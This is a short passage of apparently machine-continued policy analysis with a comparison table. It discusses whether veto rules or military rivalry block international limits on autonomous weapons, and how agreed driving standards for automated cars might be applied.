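| One country's rules for its own autonomous weapons | The weapons and the rivalry | A single government can decide |
| The ban on cluster munitions | Rivalry between armed forces | No country had a veto |

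The laser protocol shows that a consensus rule doesn't always prevent a binding agreement. The draft driving regulation suggests that experts from many countries can agree on wording for cars, although that is easier than applying it in the same way. National rules on weapons would be the most useful comparison, because governments have complete authority over their own armed forces. If they still refuse to limit these weapons, rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. If many adopt strict limits at home and only resist putting them in a treaty, the problem is more likely the procedure or a lack of trust.

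Researchers would also have to study what happens after people agree on a text. The British standard will face a much harder test when a minister has to decide about a car that is safer overall than careful drivers but more dangerous to cyclists.
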